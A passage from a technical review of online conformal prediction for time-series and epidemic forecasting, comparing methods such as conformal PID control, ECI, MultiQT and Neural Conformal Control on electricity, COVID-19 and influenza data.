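| Autoregression | Conformal PID | 90.0% | 0.178 | 0.177 | 2 |

PID and ACI had the same coverage, but the typical PID interval was less than half as wide. With the Transformer as the base forecaster, at least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the scorecaster, which has a seasonal component and could learn how the errors varied over the day. They expect gains this large only when the base forecaster is imperfect, as it was here. The scorecaster also had more recent data, since by evening the Transformer's forecast was many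 hours old, while the scorecaster could use every error up to the last half hour.

A later test on the same demand data supports the caveat. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, compared several methods using Prophet, an autoregression and Theta as base forecasters. Their method, ECI, has neither an integrator nor a scorecaster, so they could measure the effect of PID's scorecaster alone by adding it to ECI. Coverage was between 89.8% and 90.3% in every case, and the table gives the average widths.

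| Method | Prophet | Autoregression | Theta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile tracker | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.081 |
| Conformal PID | 0.207 | 0.434 | 0.413 |
| ECI | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| ECI with PID's scorecaster | 0.193 | 0.420 | 0.395 |

The scorecaster halved the width of the intervals around Prophet's poor demand forecasts. With the two better forecasters, it made ECI's intervals three to six times as wide. PID's results follow the same pattern, so its success with Prophet and its failure with the other two both come from the scorecaster.

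The autoregression's results seem to contradict the first experiment, in which PID's intervals had an average width of 0.177. The retraining schedule probably explains the difference. In that experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues appear to have retrained the autoregression only intermittently, as they did the Transformer, which left errors for the scorecaster to correct. An autoregression that receives each new value before the next forecast leaves far fewer errors.

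### What the user has to choose

The first decision is whether to use a scorecaster and, if so, which one. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend one when the base forecaster is costly or impractical to retrain, or when the person adjusting the intervals has data that the forecaster lacked. A public health agency that combines forecasts from outside teams may meet both conditions. In their COVID-19 experiment, the scorecaster used data from all 50 US states to adjust forecasts for one state. The method in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) omits the scorecaster because its base forecaster can itself learn from incoming data.

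The user also has to set the tracker's step size, K_I and C_sat. For K_I, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using a guess at the largest possible score. If the guess is based on a quiet period, the corrections during a wave will stay small until the excess of misses is close to its limit.

C_sat is harder to set. Angelopoulos and colleagues want coverage to be at least 1 − α − δ by time T, for a tolerance δ that the user picks, and they give the formula

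C_sat = (2/π)(⌈δ log T⌉ − 1/log T).

The formula for C_sat rounds up, which makes it far too lenient for short records. With two years of weekly forecasts and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it gives about 0.50. The integrator forces a hit only at an excess of about 18 misses, though the tolerance allows five. Solving the theorem's bound for C_sat directly gives 0.12. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses another version, (2/π)log(Tδ), which gives 1.05 and allows an excess of 37 misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer their formula only as a starting point for tuning, and it does not guarantee that weekly forecasts will stay within the tolerance.

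The PID function in Wang and Girolimetto's software has eight arguments for such choices, including switches that turn the integrator and the scorecaster on or off.

### Methods that tune or replace the controller

To test how much the numerical constants matter, Liu and colleagues ran 343 controllers on one simulated series, with the same forecasts and scorecaster but different step sizes and values of K_I and C_sat. Coverage ranged only from 90.1% to 90.9%, against a 90% target, so it gave little basis for choosing among them. The standard settings produced intervals with an average width of 0.360, compared with 0.348 for the controller with the narrowest intervals.

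Nobody can know the best controller in advance, so PID-Expert runs all 343 and takes a weighted average of their thresholds. A controller loses weight when its intervals are wide or miss the true value, and the penalty for misses rises whenever the combined interval misses. On the simulated series, this gave a width of 0.352. Compared with the standard settings, PID-Expert's intervals were 5% to 7% narrower for hourly bike-share trips in Washington and 2% to 3% narrower for industrial electricity demand in Ordos, China, with nearly the same coverage. DtACI did about as well on both datasets. These differences are small compared with the effect of a scorecaster in the New South Wales data.

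The coverage theorem does not apply to the averaged threshold, because each controller's integrator counts its own misses and not those of the combined interval. Liu and colleagues prove only that the long-run miss rate will not exceed α, under the added assumption that the chance of a miss falls below α once the penalty for misses is high enough.

ECI instead changes the tracker so that the size of an error matters. Its update is

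q_{t+1} = q_t + η[err_t − α + (s_t − q_t) f′(s_t − q_t)],

where f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and f′ is its slope. The last term enlarges the step when the score is some distance from the threshold, but it fades again at great distances so that a single freak value cannot blow up the next interval. In the New South Wales test, ECI's intervals were about 12% narrower than the plain tracker's with each of the two better forecasters. Part of this may come from its step size, which Wu and colleagues scaled to recent scores while keeping the tracker's fixed.

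For epidemic counts, the curve would need rescaling. With the default setting, the extra term is largest when the score is about 1.5 units from the threshold and is almost zero at 10 units. If the unit is one death, nearly every miss in a wave would count as an outlier, and ECI would respond much like the plain tracker. ECI's guarantee is also weaker, because the general bound on the coverage gap includes a term that does not shrink with time, and a stricter theorem requires, at a 90% target, a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score.

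Li and Rodríguez replace most of the controller with a neural network that predicts the quantiles of the next score from past scores, thresholds and misses, along with other data such as the region. The network acts as a scorecaster, but its training loss also penalizes drift in recent coverage. A correction like the tracker's then shifts each predicted threshold according to the miss rate over a recent window, so the shift is small when recent coverage is close to the target. They acknowledge that performance can be sensitive to the network's settings and that its intervals are wider than those of other methods on a few datasets.

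## Forecasts several weeks ahead and at many quantile levels

ACI adjusts each interval according to whether the previous one contained the observed value, and it targets a single coverage level. In forecast hubs, however, a four-week-ahead forecast cannot be scored for four weeks, and the team has to issue three more in the meantime. Teams also submit up to 23 quantiles for each place and horizon, and the quantiles must be in increasing order.

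### The update with a delay

Let err_t now be the result of the forecast issued in week t, and let h be the horizon. The result arrives in week t + h, just before that week's forecast. The update becomes

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_{t+1−h}),

and the level stays at α_1 until the first result is in. With h = 1, this is the original rule.

The proof of long-run coverage relied on the fact that a miss cannot happen while the level is below 0. That is still true of the level at which the forecaster issued the interval, but the current level may be much lower by the time the miss is known. Suppose the forecast from week s misses, so α_s was at least 0. When its result takes effect, the level has gone through h updates since week s, each of which lowered it by at most γ(1 − α). The level therefore never drops below −hγ(1 − α). By the same argument, it never rises above 1 + hγα. Adding up the updates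 as before gives

|(number of misses)/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + hγ)/(Tγ).

The delay adds (h − 1)/T to the bound. For four-week-ahead forecasts with a 90% coverage target and γ = 0.05, the bound after two years rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The limit on excess misses rises from 2.9 to 5.6, so the lowest possible coverage over two years falls from about 87% to about 85%.

Delay therefore has little effect on the miss rate over a long record, but it can raise the rate substantially within a wave. At a horizon of four weeks, a ten-week wave that starts when the level is 0.1 can contain six misses, compared with three without delay.

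Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, gives each horizon its own working level and uses this delayed update. The paper states the original bound for every horizon, with no term for the delay, on the grounds that each horizon runs its own ACI. That bound can fail because the update responds to misses late. With a 90% coverage target, γ = 1 and h = 4, the first four forecasts can all miss before any result arrives, which puts the miss rate 0.9 above its target when the stated bound allows 0.475. For the same target and horizon, the bound does hold for any γ up to about 0.3, which includes ordinary step sizes, because the term for the starting level is large enough to offset the extra misses caused by the delay.

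### A wave that turns before the correction arrives

This example uses the same state as before, with a fixed list of 100 past errors and γ = 0.05. Four successive forecasts are off by 90 deaths during a wave, and later ones are off by 20. The table compares the margins if each forecast could be scored immediately with those if scoring takes four weeks.

| Week of issue | Error | Level, scored at once | Margin | Level, scored after four weeks | Margin |
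| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.055 | 55 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.01 | 85 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 4 | 90 | −0.035 | infinite | 0.1 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.03 | infinite | 0.055 | 55 |
| 6 | 20 | −0.025 | infinite | 0.01 | 85 |
| 7 | 20 | −0.02 | infinite | −0.035 | infinite |
| 8 | 20 | −0.015 | infinite | −0.08 | infinite |
| 11 | 20 | 0 | 100 | −0.065 | infinite |

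With the delay, all four forecasts for the wave miss, and the margin starts to grow only after the large errors have ended. The four misses then take effect one after another, although the intervals issued in the meantime would have been wide enough. The level returns to 0 in week 24, after 17 infinite intervals, compared with seven without the delay.

Using separate levels for the two ends of the interval would make the timing worse. Forecasts tend to be too low during the growth phase, and those misses would raise the upper end just as counts began to fall below the lower end.

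It is unclear whether the step size should be larger or smaller at longer horizons. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests a larger one, since forecasts further ahead may need more adaptation. But a bound on the pinball loss of a delayed quantile tracker, from *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025), suggests a smaller one. The step size that minimizes this bound is proportional to 1/√(2h − 1), where h is the horizon in weeks, so it is about 2.6 times smaller at four weeks than at one.

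The one direct comparison is on hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, up to five hours ahead. Hallberg Szabadváry set a 30% target miss rate for the fifth hour. The miss rate was 29.5% with γ = 0.005 and 29.8% with γ = 0.013. The larger step therefore came only 0.3 percentage points closer to the target, while its intervals were 2% wider and the level swung dramatically. The paper presents these runs as illustrations rather than experiments. The runs also used a lower coverage target for later hours, which kept the intervals narrow. With a 90% target throughout, the fifth-hour intervals were three times as wide as the first-hour ones. A hub team cannot lower its target for later horizons, because it must submit the same quantile levels at every horizon.

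### Overlapping errors

Forecasts made several weeks ahead have overlapping errors. Suppose weekly admissions change by unpredictable shocks and the base forecaster predicts no change. The error of the four-week forecast from week 10 is then the sum of the shocks in weeks 11 to 14, and the error of the one from week 11 is the sum of those in weeks 12 to 15. The two errors share three of their four shocks, so their correlation is 0.75. The errors of four-week forecasts issued four or more weeks apart have no shocks in common. In general, the errors of h-week forecasts form a moving average of order h − 1, or MA(h − 1). Errors at different horizons from the same week are also related, since the four-week error is the three-week error plus one more shock.

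Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, show that both patterns hold approximately for a broad class of series in which each value depends on earlier ones, even if that dependence changes over time. They build the patterns into conformal PID control. Their first method, MPID, runs a separate controller for each horizon and each end of the interval, using only results that have already arrived. The second, AcMCP (autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction), has its own scorecaster, which combines an MA(h − 1) model of past h-week errors with a regression that predicts the h-week error from the shorter-horizon errors of the same forecast. Those shorter-horizon errors are also still unknown, so the method substitutes predictions for them, one horizon at a time.

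This scorecaster cannot predict the base forecast's error if that forecast already made the best use of all available data. The MA part is limited further, because an MA(3) model predicts only the average past error beyond three weeks after its last observation. A four-week forecast issued today falls beyond that limit, since it comes due four weeks after the latest known error. Predicting the average corrects lasting bias, which helps if the base forecast is always too low, but the correction reacts slowly when the bias changes sign at the peak of a wave.

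Wang and Hyndman prove that long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the target, however poor the scorecaster is. The guarantee needs a saturating integrator, which must rely on older outcomes when forecasts are made several weeks ahead. When it forces an interval to contain its outcome, the outcomes for the previous h − 1 intervals are still unknown. At a 90% target, the excess of misses can therefore pass its limit by up to 3.6 at four weeks ahead, compared with 0.9 at one week. Wang and Girolimetto note that longer horizons also need more history.

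In forecasts of electricity demand and spending on eating out, AcMCP often gave narrower intervals than MPID with similar coverage, especially at longer horizons. It did not consistently beat a simpler adaptive method whose step size Wang and Hyndman had tuned on the test data. This comparison favours the simpler method, because a forecaster working in real time could not tune the step size that way.

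### When a count is revised

Health authorities often revise the counts that ACI uses for its updates. Suppose the forecast is 200 deaths with a margin of 40, and the first reported count is 230. ACI records a hit and, with γ = 0.05, raises the level from 0.1 to 0.105. Three weeks later, late death certificates bring the count to 245, and the hit becomes a miss, so the update should have lowered the level to 0.055.

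The correction is simple because ACI's updates are additive, and the updates for a hit and a miss always differ by γ. Since the revision turned a hit into a miss, the forecaster subtracts γ, here 0.05, from the current level and replaces the error of 30 with 45 in the list of past scores. If a revision turns a miss into a hit, the forecaster adds γ instead. The equation relating the level to the number of misses then holds exactly for the revised record.

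The intervals issued in the meantime were still too narrow and cannot be changed, so a revision works like a further delay. If every count is final within r weeks of its first release, the level can fall to about −(h + r)γ, and the long-run bound loosens accordingly.

If the forecaster doesn't update the record of hits and misses when counts are revised, ACI keeps coverage of the first reported counts near the target, but coverage of the final counts can be quite different. If revisions turn one forecast in twenty from a hit into a miss and none the other way, 90% coverage becomes 85%. The theorems of Ding and colleagues, like ACI's, assume that each outcome arrives once and is final. A retrospective test that uses final counts as feedback makes a method look better than it would have been in real time, when those counts were not yet available.

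### How separate updates cross

A forecaster who needs several quantiles could run one tracker for each. Each would have the right long-run coverage, but the quantiles can end up in the wrong order. Ding and colleagues construct an example with the median and the 0.75 quantile. In a version with numbers of deaths, the base forecast is always 200 for both quantiles and η is 8. The median then rises by 4 after an outcome above it and falls by 4 otherwise, while the 0.75 quantile rises by 6 or falls by 2.

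| Week | Median | 0.75 quantile | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 210 |
| 2 | 204 | 206 | 205 |
| 3 | 208 | 204 | 206 |
| 4 | 204 | 210 | 190 |
| 5 | 200 | 208 | 190 |
| 6 | 196 | 206 | 190 |
| 7 | 192 | 204 | 198 |
| 8 | 196 | 202 | 198 |
| 9 | 200 | 200 | cycle repeats |

The forecast for week 3 gives a 75% chance of at most 204 deaths but only a 50% chance of at most 208, which is impossible. Yet each quantile has perfect coverage over the cycle, with four outcomes in eight at or below the median and six in eight at or below the 0.75 quantile.

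Sorting the two numbers before publication makes the forecast valid but moves coverage away from its target levels. In week 3 the published median would be 204, too low to cover the outcome, and the 0.75 quantile would be 208, high enough to cover it. Coverage over the cycle becomes 37.5% for the median and 87.5% for the 0.75 quantile. Replacing both numbers with their average, 206, keeps the median's coverage at 50% but still raises the 0.75 quantile's coverage to 87.5%.

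ACI's levels can cross too. Li and Rodríguez give the condition for two intervals with target miss rates α₁ < α₂. After a week in which the wider interval contains the outcome and the narrower one does not, the levels cross if γ(1 + α₁ − α₂) is larger than the gap between them. For 98% and 95% intervals at their starting levels, any γ above 0.031 is enough. In the state with 100 past errors, one error of 62 deaths with γ = 0.05 would move the 95% interval to the largest past error, 100 deaths, while the 98% interval stayed at the 98th smallest error, which is at most 85 deaths.

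These crossings are common in practice. Ding and colleagues ran a separate tracker for each of 23 quantile levels on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, and on average at least two quantiles were in the wrong order in 87% of weeks. When Li and Rodríguez applied conformal PID control without a scorecaster to influenza forecasts, none of the forecasts were valid. The CDC does not accept forecasts with crossed intervals.

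### Training a network to keep the order

Li and Rodríguez's Neural Conformal Control (NCC) uses a network to predict the margin of the narrowest interval and then a non-negative increment for each wider one, so the predicted margins cannot cross. The correction for recent misses differs by level, however, and can put the margins out of order. NCC therefore penalizes crossings during training. Before each forecast, it also trains a small extra adjustment until the share of ordered forecasts reaches a threshold set by the user. These steps reduce crossings but don't eliminate them, and Ding and colleagues report that they remain at roughly 10% of time steps. The coverage theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the correction for misses stays bounded, and showing this usually takes up most of the proof.

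Li and Rodríguez tested NCC on weekly COVID-19 hospitalizations in the 2021–22 season and on the rate of influenza-like illness in three seasons from 2021 to 2024. The base forecaster was a recurrent neural network, and each method produced eleven intervals. They compared NCC with ACI, PID without its scorecaster, the decaying weights of Barber and colleagues, and ordinary split conformal prediction at each horizon. They first sorted the intervals to make all the forecasts valid. Each cell in the table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, followed by the weighted interval score (WIS). Lower is better for both.

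| Data and horizon | NCC | ACI | Decaying weights | PID without scorecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, 1 week | 0.055 / 0.113 | 0.076 / 0.118 | 0.072 / 0.114 | 0.114 / 0.281 |
| COVID-19, 4 weeks | 0.097 / 0.213 | 0.113 / 0.221 | 0.117 / 0.217 | 0.103 / 1.98 |
| Influenza, 1 week | 0.104 / 0.134 | 0.109 / 0.116 | 0.106 / 0.113 | 0.171 / 0.120 |
| Influenza, 4 weeks | 0.105 / 0.150 | 0.138 / 0.186 | 0.145 / 0.180 | 0.161 / 0.195 |

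NCC had the best coverage in every row, though at four weeks its coverage was still about ten percentage points off target for both diseases. Its clearest gain in WIS was on influenza four weeks ahead, but at one week its influenza WIS was worse than every competitor's. The results also depended on the base forecaster. With a more accurate one for COVID-19, NCC still had the best coverage, but its WIS was worse, at 0.057 compared with 0.051 for both ACI and the decaying weights.

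PID's poor results are partly due to sorting. Before sorting, PID had the best coverage on most of the five datasets. On one of them, a record of server measurements, Li and Rodríguez show that sorting lowered coverage at levels below 50% and raised it at levels above 50%. Sorting had the same effect on the two quantiles in the toy example.

NCC can also learn from other places' data, which should help at the start of an outbreak. Li and Rodríguez trained it on only the ten weeks before the 2021–22 COVID-19 season and tested it on the next 28. Its average coverage gap soon fell below ten points, while the other methods still had large gaps in week 10. Adding data on symptom searches and neighbouring regions reduced the gap slightly for COVID-19 but not for influenza.

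### Ordered quantiles with a coverage guarantee

The method of Ding and colleagues, the multi-level quantile tracker (MultiQT), never produces a crossing and still has a proof of coverage at every level. For each quantile, it keeps a hidden offset, which it adds to the base forecast. Each week it does the following:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the base quantiles. The results may be out of order.
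2. Find the closest ordered set of quantiles, measured by squared distance, and publish it. This replaces each block of quantiles that are out of order with the block's average.
3. When the outcome arrives, check it against the published quantiles.
4. Update the hidden offsets. For the quantile at level τ, add ητ if the outcome was above the published value, and subtract η(1 − τ) otherwise.

At longer horizons, step 4 uses the latest result that has arrived. On the eight outcomes of the toy example, MultiQT works like this:

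| Week | Hidden values | Published values | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200, 200 | 200, 200 | 210 |
| 2 | 204, 206 | 204, 206 | 205 |
| 3 | 208, 204 | 206, 206 | 206 |
| 4 | 204, 202 | 203, 203 | 190 |
| 5 | 200, 200 | 200, 200 | 190 |
| 6 | 196, 198 | 196, 198 | 190 |
| 7 | 192, 196 | 192, 196 | 198 |
| 8 | 196, 202 | 196, 202 | 198 |
| 9 | 200, 200 | 200, 200 | cycle repeats |

The published quantiles are always in order, and they cover exactly 50% and 75% of the outcomes.

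Both parts of the design are necessary. If the hidden offsets were updated using their own hits and misses, the method would be the same as averaging afterwards, which failed above. Starting each update from the published values would also fail, because it would erase part of the record of past misses. In a two-week cycle that Ding and colleagues construct, this second change would make the quantiles at levels 0.2 and 0.3 cover 0% and 50% of outcomes, respectively.

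The telescoping argument applies to the hidden offsets. After T results, the gap between a quantile's coverage and its level is exactly (first hidden offset − latest hidden offset)/(ηT). The proof must still show that the hidden offsets stay bounded, and the way they update when quantiles are tied helps. When the method publishes two quantiles at the same value, the outcome is above both or above neither. The hidden offset for the higher level then rises by more or falls by less than the one for the lower level, so the update moves the two quantiles toward the right order.

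If no base quantile is ever off by more than R and the offsets start at 0, the square root of the summed squared coverage gaps over all m levels is at most

√(m(2h − 1)/T + 2Rm²/(ηdT)),

where d is the distance from the most extreme level to 0 or 1. This goes to zero, but very slowly. For the hub's 23 levels, which run from 0.01 to 0.99, with R equal to ten step sizes, the bound falls to 1 only after more than a million weeks. The delay hardly matters here, because almost all of the bound comes from the second term. Ding and colleagues prove a faster rate, 1/T, when the base forecast is a single number. They do not know whether it also holds for quantile forecasts.

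MultiQT also has a guarantee that bounds its pinball loss relative to the best fixed offsets in hindsight. Offsets of zero leave the forecasts unchanged, so the bound limits how much MultiQT can worsen them. With errors of up to 100 deaths, two years of data and the best step size, the bound allows the average loss per quantile to exceed that of the raw forecast by 14 deaths at one week ahead and by 37 at four weeks. These limits are too loose to be reassuring, so the case for MultiQT depends on its results with real forecasts.

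Ding and colleagues used state-level forecasts of COVID-19 deaths that 15 teams had sent to the US hub, at 23 quantile levels and horizons of one to four weeks. Each horizon had 750 series, one for each combination of team and state, with 68 to 152 weeks of forecasts. They adjusted each series separately. The step size was a tenth of the 90th percentile of the absolute errors in the previous 50 weeks, so it changed over time, whereas the theorem assumes a constant step size.

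Averaged over the states, the coverage gap shrank for every team at every horizon, in most cases to nearly zero. Pinball loss stayed about the same or improved slightly. The loss result is more informative because the telescoping equation nearly guarantees correct average coverage. With a constant step, a hidden offset that ends three steps from its start after 100 weeks means a coverage gap of only three percentage points. Erratic quantiles could also achieve this coverage, but the stable loss shows that the method did not produce them.

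The experiment compared MultiQT only with the unadjusted forecasts, so it does not show whether MultiQT beats NCC or sorted trackers. The coverage figures are also averages over whole records, which can hide misses that cluster in waves. Ding and colleagues suggest adding a scorecaster that uses the correlation between horizons, as AcMCP does, but have not tested one.

### Combining teams for many kinds of users

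MultiQT corrects one team's forecasts. A hub must also combine forecasts from many teams, and which team is best depends on how a user weighs errors. Suppose a hospital has 250 beds and must decide whether to pay for more. If extra capacity costs a tenth as much as a shortage, the hospital should expand when the 0.9 quantile of admissions is above 250. For this hospital, an error matters only if the forecast quantile and the outcome fall on different sides of 250. A false alarm costs 0.1 and a missed surge costs 0.9, in units of the cost of a shortage. A hospital with 400 beds might prefer a different team.

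Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, design a combined forecast for all such users at once. Practically every scoring rule that rewards honest quantiles is a weighted mixture of these threshold losses. The pinball loss, for example, weights all thresholds equally. A forecast that does nearly as well as every team at every threshold and level therefore does nearly as well as the best team under any of these scoring rules, a property called omniprediction.

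The algorithm keeps a weight for each combination of team, quantile level and threshold. A weight grows when the combined forecast has done worse than that team for that quantile level and threshold. Each week, the algorithm chooses the quantiles that minimize the weighted loss relative to the teams, assuming the worst possible outcome. It may have to choose randomly between at most two nearby values for each quantile, but it can coordinate these choices so that the quantiles never cross.

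If scores lie between 0 and 1, then with m thresholds, N levels, B teams and a standard learning rate, the average excess over the best team across T weeks is at most 4√(log(mNB)/T) under any of the scoring rules. With 1,000 thresholds, 23 levels, 18 teams and 127 weeks, the bound is 1.28, which is more than the largest possible loss of 1. The theorem also assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, which is not true for forecasts two to four weeks ahead.

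Kim and colleagues tested the method on weekly COVID-19 hospitalizations from December 2020 to June 2023. They combined forecasts from 18 teams for the 50 states, Washington, DC, and the whole country, at 23 quantile levels and four horizons. Their comparison included two ensembles from the pandemic, including the hub's own, and a simpler method that weights the teams separately at each level by their pinball loss.

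The new method consistently beat both ensembles on pinball loss and on the largest excess over any team at any threshold, and by more at longer horizons. It beat the simpler weighting method slightly on the second measure and by more on pinball loss, mainly at three and four weeks. For both the new method and the simpler one, most of these results use the learning rate that turned out best in hindsight, which no forecaster could have known, whereas the ensembles were not tuned this way. For the national series, however, Kim and colleagues also tried a fixed rate taken from the theory, and the new method still did at least as well as both ensembles at every horizon.

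Omniprediction's guarantee only compares the combined forecast with the teams' forecasts, so it does not ensure coverage. The combined quantiles always lie between the lowest and highest values the teams submitted. If every team's highest quantile is too low at the start of a wave, the combined forecast will be too low too. MultiQT can move beyond the submitted values, but only after the data show that earlier forecasts missed.

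## Tests on COVID-19 cases, influenza and dengue

The long-run guarantees are weak over two or three years of weekly data, so online adjustment in epidemic forecasting has to be judged mainly by its performance on real disease records. Few studies have tested ACI or methods derived from it on such records. Several others adjust the intervals without using feedback on whether earlier intervals contained the observed values, and their results give a rough baseline for methods that do use it.

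### COVID-19 cases in US counties

Gibbs and Candès tested DtACI, the version of ACI that tunes its own step size, on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties. The forecasts were for each county's seven-day average of confirmed cases, and the target coverage was 90%.

The base forecaster was a linear regression on the county's case counts one, two and three weeks before the target date and on survey results from the same three dates. The survey ran on Facebook and measured the share of people who knew someone in their community with COVID-19. Gibbs and Candès refitted the regression every day on about two weeks of data, with the same seven coefficients for all 3,243 counties. They left out counties with missing survey results.

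The conformity score was the forecast's error divided by the change in cases over the week. If cases rose from 200 to 250 and the forecast was 260, the error is 10, the change is 50 and the score is 0.2. A score above 1 means that assuming no change would have been more accurate. Like the normalized score for stock volatility, this ratio should be steadier than the raw error.

Gibbs and Candès ran DtACI separately for each county, but each run used a list of past scores pooled from the previous day across every county with data. A county at level 0.05 would therefore use the 95th percentile of the previous day's national scores as its threshold. Pooling supplies thousands of recent scores, whereas a single county has only a short and partly outdated record. When forecasts get worse across the country, the threshold rises the next day, before any county's level has moved much.

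Pooling uses scores from other places but does not model how the places depend on each other. It gives a neighbouring county no more weight than one across the country, and it does not limit how many counties can have intervals that miss the observed value on the same day.

Gibbs and Candès show coverage over moving windows of 200 days for four counties, all large urban centres that went through several waves. DtACI and AgACI both kept coverage close to 90% in all four counties, while MVP, a bucket method, gave inconsistent coverage. With a fixed level, coverage swung widely in one county and stayed off target in another.

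These four counties had complete data and large counts, so they were probably among the easier ones to forecast. There are no summary figures for the rest. A 200-day window is also longer than many waves, so coverage could be 90% over the window even if the intervals missed twenty days in a row at the start of a wave.

The timing of the feedback also made the task easier. Each forecast was made a week ahead, but the formula for its interval uses scores from the day before the outcome. A health department that published both together would not have had those scores. Consecutive seven-day averages share six of their seven days, so yesterday's error is a good predictor of today's.

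### What the county prediction sets look like

The larger problem is the shape of the prediction sets. Suppose a county had 200 cases last week and the forecast is 260. The set contains every count c for which |260 − c| is at most the threshold times |200 − c|. Because c appears on both sides, the set is not always an interval:

| Threshold | Counts in the prediction set |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 240 to 320 |
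| 1 | 230 and above |
| 2 | 140 and below, or 220 and above |

With a threshold of 2, the set includes a fall to 50 cases and a rise to 5,000, but not an unchanged count.

At a level of 0.1, the threshold is below 1 only if the regression beat the no-change forecast in about 90% of counties the day before. That would be surprising for a regression with seven shared coefficients, given that most of the teams Lopez and colleagues evaluated could not beat a similar baseline at the state level. Small counties make it even harder, because the score is infinite when the count has not changed and the forecast is even slightly wrong.

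Most of the 90% sets in this experiment were therefore probably unbounded. Gibbs and Candès report coverage but not widths, so their results cannot rule this out. The experiment is decent evidence that DtACI can find a working level through several waves, but not that its intervals were useful for county planning. A simpler score, such as the error divided by the forecast, would have avoided the problem as long as the threshold stayed finite.

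### Six seasons of influenza-like illness

Susmann and colleagues report interval widths as well as coverage in their influenza case study. They used forecasts from FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. These were one-week-ahead forecasts of the national percentage of doctor visits by patients with influenza-like symptoms, weighted by population.

Susmann and colleagues used only the point forecasts from the base forecasters, which were a mix of statistical and mechanistic models. They left out two models that had performed poorly and several whose forecasts duplicated another model's. They took logarithms of forecasts and outcomes, which keeps the intervals above zero and makes the margin proportional to the forecast. They used the 2010–11 season as a warm-up and tested on the six seasons from 2011–12 to 2016–17.

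The tests compared AgACI, DtACI, scale-free gradient descent and SAOCP at coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. For every base forecaster, coverage was within ten percentage points of each target. Scale-free gradient descent did best, with coverage errors close to zero for all the base forecasters, although it had covered too few outcomes in the simulated shift described earlier.

It succeeded with a step size that was probably larger than the recipe would give. The step size depends on the largest error in the warm-up season, which the code measures in percentage points, although the algorithm then works with logarithms. Illness rates are usually above 1%, where errors are larger in percentage points than in logarithms.

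The four methods produced intervals of similar average width, with SAOCP's slightly narrower. Widths ranged from roughly 0.3 to 1.2 on the log scale, depending on the base forecaster and the target. At a width of 0.7, a forecast of 3% has an interval from about 2.1% to 4.3%. SAOCP's widths fluctuated most from week to week, and those of AgACI and DtACI fluctuated least.

The intervals performed less well within seasons. Susmann and colleagues plot the 90% intervals around the forecasts of one statistical model, which predicted too little illness for much of the 2011–12 season. All four methods responded by widening the interval at both ends, which made the lower end unrealistically low. If the forecast is 2% and the outcome is repeatedly 3%, an interval that is symmetric on the log scale and reaches up to 3% must also reach down to 1.3%. The same thing happened as illness rose in the 2012–13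 season. Updating the two ends separately would avoid this, but separate updates can respond badly when the trend reverses.

The methods also treated the last forecast of spring and the first of autumn as consecutive steps, so each season began with the margin from the end of the previous one. Coverage over all six seasons combined cannot show whether that margin was too narrow when the next epidemic began to grow.

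The case study did not compare the adaptive methods with a fixed-level method or with the FluSight models' own probability distributions. It therefore shows that several adaptive methods work acceptably on influenza data, but not how much the adaptation contributed. The evidence is also narrower than the number of base forecasters suggests, because they all predicted the same national series. One unexpectedly early season would produce misses for most of them at once.

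### The largest recent error as a margin

Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020) used a much simpler adjustment in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, before ACI existed. In *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, they predicted each US county's cumulative deaths 7 and 14 days ahead. They published new forecasts daily, which the nonprofit Response4Life used to decide which hospitals most needed medical supplies.

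For each county, the base forecaster averaged two models, giving more weight to whichever had recently done better there. One continued the county's recent trend in a straight line. The other assumed exponential growth and used data from all counties, including cases and deaths in neighbouring ones.

Altieri and colleagues divided each of the last five days' errors by that day's forecast and used the largest result to set the interval. If the largest was 20% and the new forecast was 150 deaths, the interval ran from 120 to 180. They raised the lower end if it was below the latest count, since cumulative deaths should not fall.

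If the five past errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new one is the largest with probability 1/6, so coverage is 5/6, or about 83%. Altieri and colleagues used only five days, and relative errors, to make this assumption more plausible. They checked it in twelve counties by ranking the six errors each day. Exchangeable errors would each have an average rank of 3.5, and most averages were close to that. As they acknowledge, this does not prove exchangeability. A new error that always ranked highest during growth and lowest during decline could also average 3.5, and the intervals would then miss throughout the growth phase.

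The results for 2020 were:

| Counties and dates | Mean coverage, 7 days ahead | Mean coverage, 14 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All counties, April 11 to May 10 | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| All counties, May 11 to June 20 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| About 700 counties, from their tenth death until June 20 | 87.9% | 87.9% |

The first two rows overstate performance because more than 70% of counties had recorded two or fewer deaths by May 1, and a count that stays at zero is easy to cover. The last row is more informative, and its coverage is still above 83%.

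In those 700 counties, the median interval width was 47% of the cumulative death count at 7 days and 103% at 14 days. In a county with 100 deaths so far and ten new ones a week, a 7-day interval 47 deaths wide is almost five times the weekly toll and very wide for planning next week's hospital beds.

Many of the worst failures followed sudden jumps in reporting. Philadelphia recorded two new deaths between April 28 and May 3, then 201 on May 4. New York State added 3,778 probable deaths to its count on April 14, and the forecasts for its counties were far too high for a while afterwards. No adjustment based on past errors can anticipate such a jump, but the five-day rule quickly drops the errors it causes, whereas a long list of past errors would keep them for months.

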